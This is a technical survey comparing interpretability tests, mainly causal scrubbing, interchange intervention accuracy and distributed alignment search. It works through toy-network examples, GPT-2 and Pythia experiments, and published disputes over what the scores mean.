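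In the "*a* OR *b*" network, *b* plays the same part as *x*₂. It is unrelated to the label, so it is noise in explaining the network's accuracy on this dataset. The hypothesis correctly predicts that the accuracy will stay at 75% if *b* comes from another input. A comment on Scheurer and colleagues' post describes causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction of a hypothesis, and notes that a false hypothesis can lead to true predictions.

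Commenters on the same post disagreed about whether a correct average is enough. One argued that a researcher may want to know why a model does well on one dataset to predict whether it will do well on another, and that understanding random interference wouldn't help. Another replied that a mechanism with no net effect on the first dataset may be decisive on the second. For example, a network may contain remnants of memorised data that do no harm until the inputs change.

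The small network's behavior supports the second commenter's view. On new data where *b* is always 1, the network always outputs 1, and its accuracy falls to 50% if *a* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Where *b* is always 0, its accuracy rises to 100%. A researcher who believed that the network copied *a* would predict neither change. Redwood's score is adequate for testing a claim about average performance on the data at hand, but testing a claim about what the network computes requires comparing individual cases.

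Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each input. Redwood's researchers told them that Redwood had begun to do this. One commenter suggested averaging the absolute differences between the intact and scrubbed losses. For the "*a* OR *b*" network, this gives 0.25, whereas the difference between the average losses is 0.

Another suggestion, which Redwood's method permits, was to use the intact network's outputs as the labels. The intact loss is then 0 and the scrubbed loss is 0.25. The shuffled loss is 0.375, because two independent outputs of this network agree 62.5% of the time. The percentage recovered is (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375, or 33%, for the same hypothesis and replacements that scored 100% before.

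Comparing outputs still can't detect that a hypothesis has left out two mechanisms that offset each other on every input, as in the earlier rule-of-thumb example, because the outputs match anyway.

A stricter option, also from the comments, is to score a hypothesis by the worst replacements it allows. The hypothesis about *a* allows the researcher to always take B's activation from an input where *b* is 1. The network then always outputs 1, is right half the time and recovers 0% of the loss. If *b* is always 0, the network is always right and recovers 200%. Drawing the input at random mixes these two cases and gives the score of 100%. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that a worst-case score would avoid their examples of cancellation, but thought it might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

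### What a percentage means

The percentage also depends on the zero point. Shuffling gives a confident network a high baseline loss, because it produces many confident wrong answers, which log loss penalises heavily. When Redwood tested all three claims about the parenthesis checker together, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, which it reported as 72% recovered. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573. With that model as the zero point, the same result would be about −113%.

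Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network remained very confident even when it was wrong. They expected that rescaling its outputs to make it less confident would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. A critic replied that, without a very thorough justification, the researchers should not expect anyone else to care about scores worse than a constant guess.

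A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret about the work was having thought he knew how to interpret its numbers. He now said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The actual scores were low enough that he considered the explanations only partially correct, and he didn't know whether a partially correct explanation was good enough for making AI systems safe or too incomplete to be useful.

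Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether people can use them for a task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail or telling apart two mechanisms it uses. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to search for explanations, but success at the task would decide whether the project had worked. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text, because this is a good way to get a useful model, but then judge them largely by the quality of what they write.

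In a later review, Shlegeris still called the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, "by a pretty large margin". But he no longer expected anyone to find very faithful explanations of realistic networks, so measuring faithfulness mattered less to him. He said researchers who work with a model's internals should instead test their techniques on practical tasks.

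Usefulness is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it measures something different. An explanation could help someone find inputs that cause failures even if it is wrong about much of the network.

### Stating what the average covers

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a more limited problem, the uncertainty in the scores themselves. Researchers usually run a few thousand interventions and report one number, often after checking the results along the way. Asiaee has them first declare which inputs and interventions the score is an average over:

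θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π.

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for a single run. IIA has this form. Log loss has no upper limit, so a researcher would have to cap it before using it as Y.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, but not if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. The more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value of θ. If a value is correct, a gambler betting against it has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The researcher can discard every value for which the stake has grown that much, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

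Asiaee tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The proposed explanations were simplified versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The interventions swapped each remaining neuron's activation, with a fixed probability, for its activation on another image.

The swap probability had a large effect. One simplified network, which kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most, agreed with the original in 99.0% of interventions when the swap probability was 10%, but in only 68.9% when it was 50%. At 10%, 64 runs were enough to certify an agreement of at least 90%, while a simpler type of confidence sequence, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,141. At 50%, none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%.

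At the higher swap probability, the score also depended on the measure of disagreement. In one comparison, counting matching answers gave a score of 67.4%, while a capped measure of the distance between predicted probabilities gave 57.8%. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so chance did not explain the difference. For swap probabilities of 20% or less, Asiaee detected no difference between the measures.

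The other main experiment used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Asiaee ran the model on an altered sentence, restored some attention heads' activations from the original sentence, and measured how much of the preference for the correct name returned. Restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the preference on average, so most of the additional heads made little difference to this score. Wang and colleagues had also found this with a simpler circuit. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 357 runs for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit.

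Asiaee notes that such guarantees cover how accurately a score is estimated, not whether it captures the mechanism of interest. With enough runs, a researcher could confirm as precisely as they like that the hypothesis about the "*a* OR *b*" network recovers 100% of the loss and has an IIA of 75%.

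## How finely a hypothesis divides the network

A hypothesis refers to parts of a network, and the researcher decides how large those parts are. A part can be a whole layer, one neuron or a single direction in a layer's activation space. Under both tests, this choice can change a claim's score on the same network from perfect to no better than chance.

### One network, divided two ways

Suppose an input consists of two independent fair bits, *p* and *q*, and the task is to report *p*. Node A carries both bits, node B computes *p* XOR *q*, and node C copies *q*. The output node D computes B XOR C, which cancels *q*, so D always equals *p*.

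| *p* | *q* | B (*p* XOR *q*) | C (*q*) | D (B XOR C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher first claims that A carries *p*, and treats B and C as part of the output node. Causal scrubbing replaces A's activation with one from a random input that has the same *p*. The new activation may carry a different *q*, but B and C both receive it, so *q* still cancels and the output is always right. In Stanford's test, A's activation can come from any source input. The network then outputs the source's *p*, as the high-level model predicts, so IIA is also 100%.

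The researcher could also treat B and C as separate parts and claim that each carries *p*. The high-level model then has two copies of *p* and outputs 1 if both are 1. Scrubbing draws one input for B and another for C, each with the same *p* as the reference input. For example, B's activation might come from 1, 1 and C's from 1, 0 when the reference input is 1, 0. Both activations are 0, so D outputs 0 although *p* is 1. This kind of error occurs whenever the two inputs have different values of *q*, which is half the time, so the scrubbed network is right 50% of the time and recovers 0% of the loss.

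Stanford's test gives the same result. If the researcher replaces only B's activation, D outputs the source's *p* XOR the source's *q* XOR the base's *q*. The two values of *q* no longer cancel, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the high-level model predicts, and IIA is 50%.

The second claim fails because B and C determine *p* only together. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *p* is. If the researcher merges them into one part that carries *p*, both activations come from the same input and the score returns to 100%. The correct detailed claim, that B carries *p* XOR *q* and C carries *q*, also scores 100%. A perfect score for a coarse hypothesis is therefore little evidence of what happens inside its parts.

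### Redwood's rewritings

Redwood's researchers can redraw the network in any way that keeps its outputs the same, so they can create the parts they want to make claims about.

Treeification, for example, lets researchers make a different claim about each copy of a node. In the network above, *p* matters on the path from A to B but not on the path from A to C, because C uses only *q*. To test this, the researcher gives C's copy of A an activation from an input with the same *q* and a random *p*. The output stays the same, as expected. A single claim about A could not express this, because A must carry *p* for B. In a transformer, a researcher might similarly claim that an attention head matters only to one head in the next layer.

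Stanford's recursive interventions can also test such path-specific claims, but Redwood's method encourages them as a matter of course.

Redwood's researchers can also split an activation into terms that add up to it. A layer's list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 5, the point (3, 5) is the sum of (4, 4), their average, and (−1, 1), each neuron's difference from that average. A researcher who thinks that only the average matters keeps (4, 4) and takes the other term from a random input. More generally, the split separates the part of the activation that lies in a subspace, such as a line or plane, from the rest.

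The terms of the sum can also be a predicted value and its error. Suppose a researcher thinks that a neuron's activation is twice the number of opening parentheses in a string. For a string with three, the prediction is 6. If the actual activation is 6.3, the researcher rewrites it as 6 + 0.3 and claims that the 0.3 is unimportant. Scrubbing might replace the 0.3 with an error of −0.2 from another string, which makes the activation 5.8. If the formula is poor, the errors contain information the network needs, and the loss rises. Separating the prediction from the error is useful for quantities that vary continuously, because the researcher doesn't have to find two inputs with exactly the same value. The claim that three heads in the induction experiment act as if they attended only to the current token also relies on this separation.

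Redwood proposes treating interference between features that share a neuron as an error term too. The researcher first rewrites the network as if each feature had its own component, which may make both the network and the explanation much larger.

### When a rewriting no longer describes the network

A rewriting can preserve every output and still change what the parts do. In the network above, a researcher could replace B with a node that copies *p*, and C with a node that always gives 0. D would still output *p* on every input, so Redwood's rule allows this rewriting. The claim that B carries *p* would then score 100% because it is true of the new B, even though it is false of the original.

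A more extreme rewriting could replace the whole network with a table that lists the output for each input. Because Redwood's graph includes the calculation of the loss, a researcher could even replace a network that never makes a mistake with the constant 0. Redwood knows about such cases. It designed causal scrubbing to check whether a given explanation is faithful, and the test does not ensure that the explanation describes a mechanism.

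After Jenner and colleagues published their comparison of the methods, commenters discussed how much this matters. One view was that if researchers may rewrite a network however they like, their hypotheses no longer make precise claims about the original computation. The opposing view was that the original computation may have no single correct graph, since attention heads, for instance, are not necessarily the right units. On this view, a graph is useful for showing causal relationships and dividing a problem into smaller pieces, and does not matter for its own sake. But the commenter who defended this view agreed that some applications call for limits on rewriting, such as those where it matters that several outputs depend on a single internal value rather than on separate copies of it.

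One reasonable limit would be to allow only rewritings from which a researcher can compute the original activations. Copying a node or splitting a sum meets this condition, but the lookup table fails it. The rewriting that replaces B and C also fails, because nobody can recover *p* XOR *q* from *p* and 0. This limit would rule out the crudest cases, but it is not enough.

### Stanford's groups and rotations

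The groups in Stanford's alignments cannot overlap, and in the early experiments they consisted of neurons or whole vectors. The method therefore could not describe a network in which the same neurons carry several variables at once.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂. It has two hidden neurons:

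h₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

h₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose a researcher claims that h₁ carries *x*₁ and h₂ carries *x*₂. With the base input 0, 1 and the source input 1, 1, replacing h₁ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The sum is then 1.54 and the network outputs False, but the high-level model, which now has two 1s, outputs True. The claim fails because the hidden layer has in effect rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two. If the researcher rotates the activations back, the two new coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Replacing the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs True.

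A rotation changes the axes along which a researcher measures activations but does not change the computation. In their later theory, Geiger and colleagues treat it as a translation that loses no information, so a researcher can group the new coordinates just as before. It is also a valid rewriting under Redwood's rule. The methods therefore overlap in the parts they can describe. They differ more in how researchers find those parts, because the Stanford group uses a computer to search for the rotation.

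This procedure is called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each high-level variable.
2. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable. Make the replacements in the high-level model and record its output.
3. Rotate the network's activations on all these inputs. In the base run, replace each variable's coordinates with those from its source, then rotate back and let the network finish.
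4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the output recorded in step 2.
5. Repeat with new inputs, without changing the network or the high-level model.

Méloux and colleagues call this kind of strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher starts with an algorithm and then looks for its location in the network. Any coordinates left over keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes them as holding activity that does not affect the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a later version of the search, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, to the language model Alpaca.

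The search could find *p* in the XOR network even though neither B nor C carries it. Suppose D computes XOR as |B − C|. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is proportional to B − C, which is 0 when *p* is 0, and 1 or −1 when *p* is 1. Replacing only this coordinate with its value from the source always makes the network output the source's *p*. For example, with the base 0, 0 and the source 1, 0, B becomes 0.5 and C becomes −0.5, values they never have in an ordinary run, and D becomes 1.

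### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to networks that had learned hierarchical equality. For the hypothesis with one variable for each pair, they found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100%. The best grouping of neurons in a brute-force search reached only 60%. A rival hypothesis, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in one step, had an IIA close to chance (50% on this task) in all three layers.

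They then tried to divide the result further. If the coordinates for "the first pair matches" stored the two objects, a second rotation should be able to isolate the first object. The second rotation scored only 51%, which suggests that the network represents equality itself.

The same check changed the interpretation of the other experiment, on a BERT model trained on MoNLI. In the ninth layer, the search found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But as in the XOR network, the perfect score did not settle what the aligned coordinates encoded. A second rotation could divide the coordinates for entailment into parts that encoded the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates therefore encoded the words rather than the relation between them, which the model could work out later.

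These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat optimistic. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. IIA remained at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that the search cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the rise in large layers is also a warning that the search can improve its score on a network that has learned nothing.

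### The dispute over learned directions

A search can select any direction that produces the right output after a replacement, whether or not the network normally uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network. An input *x* produces three hidden activations, *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which always equals *x*. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the signal to the output.

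Suppose a researcher replaces the average of the first two neurons and leaves everything else alone. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the average has to rise from 0.5 to 2.5, so both neurons increase by 2. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third neuron. The average differs between the two inputs only because of the disconnected neuron, and changing it affects the output only because of the dormant one, so together the two neurons form a pathway that the network never uses.

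Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second, once in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and once in the residual stream. An MLP is a block of neurons found in every transformer layer, and the residual stream is the running total to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. For each replacement, they measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

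| What they replaced | Fall in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

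Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion because most of its effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP doesn't weaken the preference. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream direction passed the same checks, so they regard it as a success for the method. They expect illusory directions to be common wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

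The Stanford group replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions facts about how a network's representations are arranged. They also argue that the check for disconnected parts rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third neuron is obviously the right answer, but part of its direction is disconnected too, because a change in the third neuron can be offset by an opposite change in the second. When Wu and colleagues remove this part and repeat the replacement, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

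Their calculation, however, depends on leaving the vector shorter after removing the disconnected part, whereas replacement along a direction normally requires restoring its length to 1. With the length restored, the hidden activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the third neuron passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the connected part of both directions is the same line in this network, so the check cannot tell them apart. The GPT-2 results, especially those from the whole-MLP replacement and the random weights, are better evidence for an illusion than the toy network.

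Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result was too weak to need an explanation. They read an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the other measure, the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, can be large even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer.

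Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction probably doesn't work for any other pair, and that it tests only the uninteresting hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer.

The two sides largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sides would reject the claim that this MLP represents name position. They disagree about which parts of a network a researcher may combine. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the third neuron.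 In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, and their argument assumes that the boundaries between such components are meaningful. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

The replication also shows that boundaries can be too narrow. No single attention head in the relevant layer gave an IIA above 0%, while the combined output of the layer's heads gave about 48%, so a researcher who tested one head at a time would have missed the variable. For learned directions, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, where no information can bypass the replacement, and confirming the result by other means.

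### Maps that fit any network

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps more general than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

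This is roughly because an activation unique to one input identifies that input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the activation and write them into separate coordinates. After a replacement, it can convert the new combination into whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Allowing only rewritings that preserve the original activations would not prevent this, because the maps are invertible.

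Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the 2023 experiments. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference that had seemed to show where the network stores the variables disappeared. Even a network with random weights reached an IIA of more than 80%.

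The experiments on the indirect object task used Pythia, a family of language models with public versions from different stages of training. The algorithm had one intermediate variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000. Rotations approached a perfect score only at the end of training, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely.

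Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this last result favours rotations, but say they cannot justify it formally. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, and there is good evidence that some networks do this. But if they allow any map, success means nothing. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

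Testing on new data is a partial safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, IIA was low, so the map had apparently memorised details of its training examples. A map that works only on its training inputs is poor evidence about a mechanism. But Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still had its misleading effect.

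Another option is to choose the parts before seeing the results of any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues selected individual neurons and directions from the networks' weights alone and fixed the list before running their tests, so they could not fit the parts to the results. This limits the search to parts recognisable in the weights, so it may miss a variable spread across many neurons.

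## Hypotheses on which the two tests disagree

Causal scrubbing and Stanford's test can give different verdicts on the same hypothesis even when the researcher divides the network the same way for both. Jenner and colleagues described such cases in 2023, in a simplified setting where each node of the high-level model corresponds to a single node of the network. They concluded that each test accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

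### Which replacements each test makes

Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that preserve the value of the corresponding high-level node, whereas Stanford's test also changes such values and uses the high-level model to predict the result. Scrubbing therefore never uses the high-level model's output, so the network and the high-level model can produce different kinds of output. For example, the network's graph may end in a loss while the high-level model ends in a yes or no.

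Jenner and colleagues describe scrubbing as leaving all the high-level values unchanged, which is slightly too strong. In Redwood's example with three numbers and a label, node A could represent "no" instead of "yes" as long as D still represented "yes".

In Jenner and colleagues' version of causal abstraction, the researcher may also replace activations that have no counterpart in the high-level model. This version allows every replacement that causal scrubbing could make on the ordinary graph, and more. Causal scrubbing would therefore be the weaker test if it did not treeify the graph.

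### Carrying the whole input forward

In the network that adds three numbers, neuron L3 computes −2 times the sum of the first two, L1 copies the third, and the output neuron combines them. Suppose a researcher claims that every neuron carries all three numbers and that the output neuron adds up the ones in L3. To replace L3's activation, causal scrubbing must use an input that agrees with the reference input on all three numbers. Only the reference input does, so the activation stays the same and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. A hypothesis that every neuron carries the entire input would recover 100% of the loss on any network for the same reason.

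Stanford's test rejects this hypothesis. If the base input is 1, 3, 5 and L3's activation comes from a run on 4, 5, 6, the high-level model predicts 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, but the network outputs 14.

The researcher could repair the prediction by having the high-level output take the first two numbers from L3's copy and the third from L1's. The prediction is then 9 + 5 = 14, and the hypothesis passes Stanford's test as well. The hypothesis is still false, because L3's activation is −8 on both (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 7), so it can't carry the third number. Full causal abstraction, which requires the commuting equation to hold for every high-level variable, rejects the repaired hypothesis because no translation can turn −8 into two different sets of numbers.

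Researchers do use hypotheses of this kind. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches a network for the connections that matter to a behaviour. In its hypotheses, each important node has a different value for every input, so its activation can't be replaced with one from another input. The unimportant nodes all take their activations from the same second input. Such a hypothesis can fail by leaving out something the network needs, but it can't be wrong about what a node represents, because it doesn't specify that. Most of Redwood's hypotheses about induction heads had the same limitation.

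A commenter on the comparison thought the restriction to value-preserving replacements was not fundamental to causal scrubbing, and suggested that nobody had yet written up an extension without it.

### Mixtures of three inputs

Treeification can make causal scrubbing the stricter test, because it combines activations in ways that ordinary interchange interventions cannot. Jenner and colleagues expected this to lead to extra rejections but gave no worked example. Such a rejection can occur in a small network whose input is two independent fair bits, *p* and *q*, and whose task is to report *p*.

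- Node B copies both bits.
- Node C copies both bits from B, and also copies *q* directly from the input.
- Node D receives B and C. It normally outputs C's *p*, but it outputs the opposite if the *q* that C got from B differs both from the *q* that C got from the input and from the *q* that D gets from B.

On an ordinary input all three copies of *q* are equal, so the network is always right. The hypothesis is that *p* travels from B to C to D and that nothing else matters.

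In Stanford's test, replacing B's activation gives C and D the same new *q* from B. Replacing C's activation gives C two equal copies of *q*, because both come from the same source. If the researcher replaces both activations, C's copies are still equal. D therefore never meets the condition for reversing its output, so IIA is 100%.

Causal scrubbing treats the connections from B to D and from the input to C as unimportant, so the three copies of *q* come from three unrelated inputs. The copy that C gets from B differs from both of the others a quarter of the time. The scrubbed network is wrong in those cases, and the hypothesis recovers only 50% of the loss. Stanford's recursive interchange interventions could produce the same mixtures, but a test limited to ordinary interchange interventions would miss the problem.

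It is debatable whether the hypothesis should fail. It leaves out part of the network, but that part never acts on a real input. Someone who wants to edit activations during a run needs to know about it, but someone who only wants to explain the network's ordinary outputs may not. Jenner and colleagues consider the benefits of this extra strictness very poorly understood.

The strictness also requires a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because treeification creates so many paths. Jenner and colleagues suggest following only a small random part of the tree, but they don't know whether this would keep the benefit. They are also unsure how well a small sample of interventions represents all those that Stanford's test allows.

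### Mechanisms that do not affect the output

Both tests compare only outputs, so both can accept a mechanism that the researcher has made up. The extreme case is a network whose output is always 1. Its input is two bits, *a* and *b*. Node A copies *a*, and node B receives A's activation and *b* but passes on only A's activation. A researcher correctly says that the output is always 1 but wrongly claims that B computes *a* XOR *b*.

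No replacement can change either model's output, so IIA is 100% and scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged. But when *a* is 0, B's activation is 0 whatever *b* is, while the high-level value is 0 or 1 depending on *b*. Full causal abstraction also compares this intermediate value, and so rejects the hypothesis.

The two tests can disagree even when the output isn't constant. A high-level model can include any number of invented steps, as long as they don't affect its final answer. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might exclude such steps, but they don't know whether it would remove the whole difference between comparing outputs and full causal abstraction.

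### Five nodes and a majority vote

Another of their examples shows why the early Stanford tests, which replaced one variable at a time, were too weak. A network has five nodes that each compute whether the input is between 5 and 10, and it outputs True if at least three of them are True. In the false high-level model, the nodes compute different functions, and the output is True if at least four are True. The table gives the values for the inputs 1, 7 and 18.

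| Nodes | Claimed job | High-level values on 1, 7, 18 | Network's activations on 1, 7, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Is the input at least 5? | False, True, True | False, True, False |
| Third and fourth | Is the input at most 10? | True, True, False | False, True, False |
| Fifth | Is the input between 5 and 10? | False, True, False | False, True, False |

Replacing a single node never reveals the mistake. If the base input is between 5 and 10, all five high-level nodes start as True, and at least four remain True after the replacement. If the base input is outside that range, at least three start as False, so at most three can be True afterwards. The high-level output is therefore always correct for the base input. The network's output is also correct, because its votes start out unanimous and changing one doesn't change the majority.

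Replacing two nodes is enough to expose it. If the base input is 1 and the first and second nodes take their values from 18, those two nodes are True in the high-level model because 18 is at least 5, and the third and fourth are True because 1 is at most 10. With four True nodes, the model outputs True. In the network, all five nodes are False because neither number is between 5 and 10. If the researcher always replaces these two nodes together from one source, and draws base and source from 1, 7 and 18, the outputs agree in six of the nine cases, an IIA of 67%.

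Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis too. On the same three inputs the intact network outputs True only for 7, so its average output, counting True as 1, is 1/3. The scrubbed average depends on the reference input:

1. If the reference input is 1, the first and second nodes can take their activations only from 1, the one input below 5. Both are False. The fifth node must come from 1 or 18 and is also False. With three nodes False, the output is False.
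2. If the reference input is 18, the third, fourth and fifth nodes are False for the same reason, and the output is again False.
3. If the reference input is 7, the first and second nodes each come from 7 or 18, and the third and fourth each come from 1 or 7. Each of these four nodes is therefore True half the time, independently of the others. The fifth can come only from 7 and is always True, so the output is True if at least two of the other four are.

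Four independent nodes have 16 equally likely combinations. Two are True in 6 of them, three in 4, and all four in 1, which makes 11. The scrubbed average is

(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 11/16) = 11/48,

or about 0.23 instead of 0.33. If the correct labels are the intact network's own outputs and the loss is 1 for each wrong answer, the hypothesis recovers about 77% of the loss.

This disagreement is now mainly historical, because the later Stanford definition allows several replacements at once. Jenner and colleagues argue that any future method should do the same, because a test that allows only one at a time can give the wrong result with as few as five nodes.

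### Rounding errors

Both tests can also reject an explanation that many people would call right. In an example from the comparison, the low-level model simulates a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) with 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model makes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Rounding to 32 bits introduces an error of up to about one part in 17 million. A double pendulum is chaotic, so a tiny difference in its starting position soon leads to a completely different motion. If the rounding error doubled at every step, it would be as large as the quantity itself after 24 steps.

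In a long simulation, the two models' outputs no longer match, so IIA is low. Causal scrubbing treats two states as equivalent if they agree to 32 bits. Replacing one with the other changes the remaining bits, and the pendulum ends up somewhere else. But if no two inputs in the dataset produce states that agree to 32 bits, scrubbing makes no replacement and the hypothesis passes.

The comparison also covers a third method, locally consistent abstractions, which checks only the step immediately after each replacement and adds up the errors. By that measure the 32-bit model is almost correct.

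### Is one test simply stricter?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the most stringent approach, locally consistent abstractions second, and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The 2023 comparison contradicts this order. If a network has two copies of the same circuit and averages their results, a hypothesis that mentions only one copy fails causal scrubbing, because the other copy runs on a random input. The same hypothesis often passes when tested with locally consistent abstractions.

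According to Jenner and colleagues, a hypothesis that satisfies full causal abstraction also passes Stanford's test and the local test. They thought there were probably no other such implications between the methods, but they had not written out a counterexample for every pair.

A researcher could set a stricter test by accepting only hypotheses that pass every test, or by applying full causal abstraction to a treeified network. Jenner was not sure that a stricter test would be desirable. It makes acceptable explanations harder to find and may require them to include more of the network. An explanation meant for detecting anomalies should stop fitting when the network handles an input in an unusual way. If the explanation has to include the unusual mechanism, it will still fit and the anomaly will go unnoticed.

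### Causal scrubbing in Stanford's terms

In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues restate causal scrubbing as a procedure called Scrub. It takes a base input and a node of the network, and returns an activation for that node:

1. If the node is an input, return its value on the base input.
2. For each incoming connection that the hypothesis leaves out, draw a random source and run Scrub on the node at the other end.
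3. For the incoming connections that the hypothesis includes, draw a source that gives the current node's high-level counterpart the same value as the base input does. Run Scrub on the nodes at the other end with this source.
4. Compute the node's activation from the results.

Each source run thus contains replacements of its own, so the whole procedure is one large recursive interchange intervention.

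The restatement treats unimportant connections differently from Redwood Research's algorithm. Redwood's algorithm runs all the unimportant parents of a node normally on the same random input. Scrub draws a separate source for each of them, and does so again for the nodes that feed them.

This can lead one test to accept a hypothesis that the other rejects. Suppose a network receives two fair bits, *x* and *z*, and must output *x*. Node X copies *x*, nodes U and V both copy *z*, and the output is X XOR U XOR V, so *z* cancels. The hypothesis is that only X matters. In Redwood's version, U and V take their values from the same input and still cancel, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. In Geiger and colleagues' version, they take their values from different inputs, and the output is right only half the time.

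Geiger and colleagues then describe scrubbing as a test of causal abstraction, using a high-level model with three variables: the input X, the output Y and a switch Z. Y is the network's normal output when Z is 0, and the behaviour that should survive scrubbing when Z is 1. Every scrubbed run of the network corresponds to setting Z to 1, so the commuting equation requires the scrubbed network to show the same behaviour as the high-level model with that setting.

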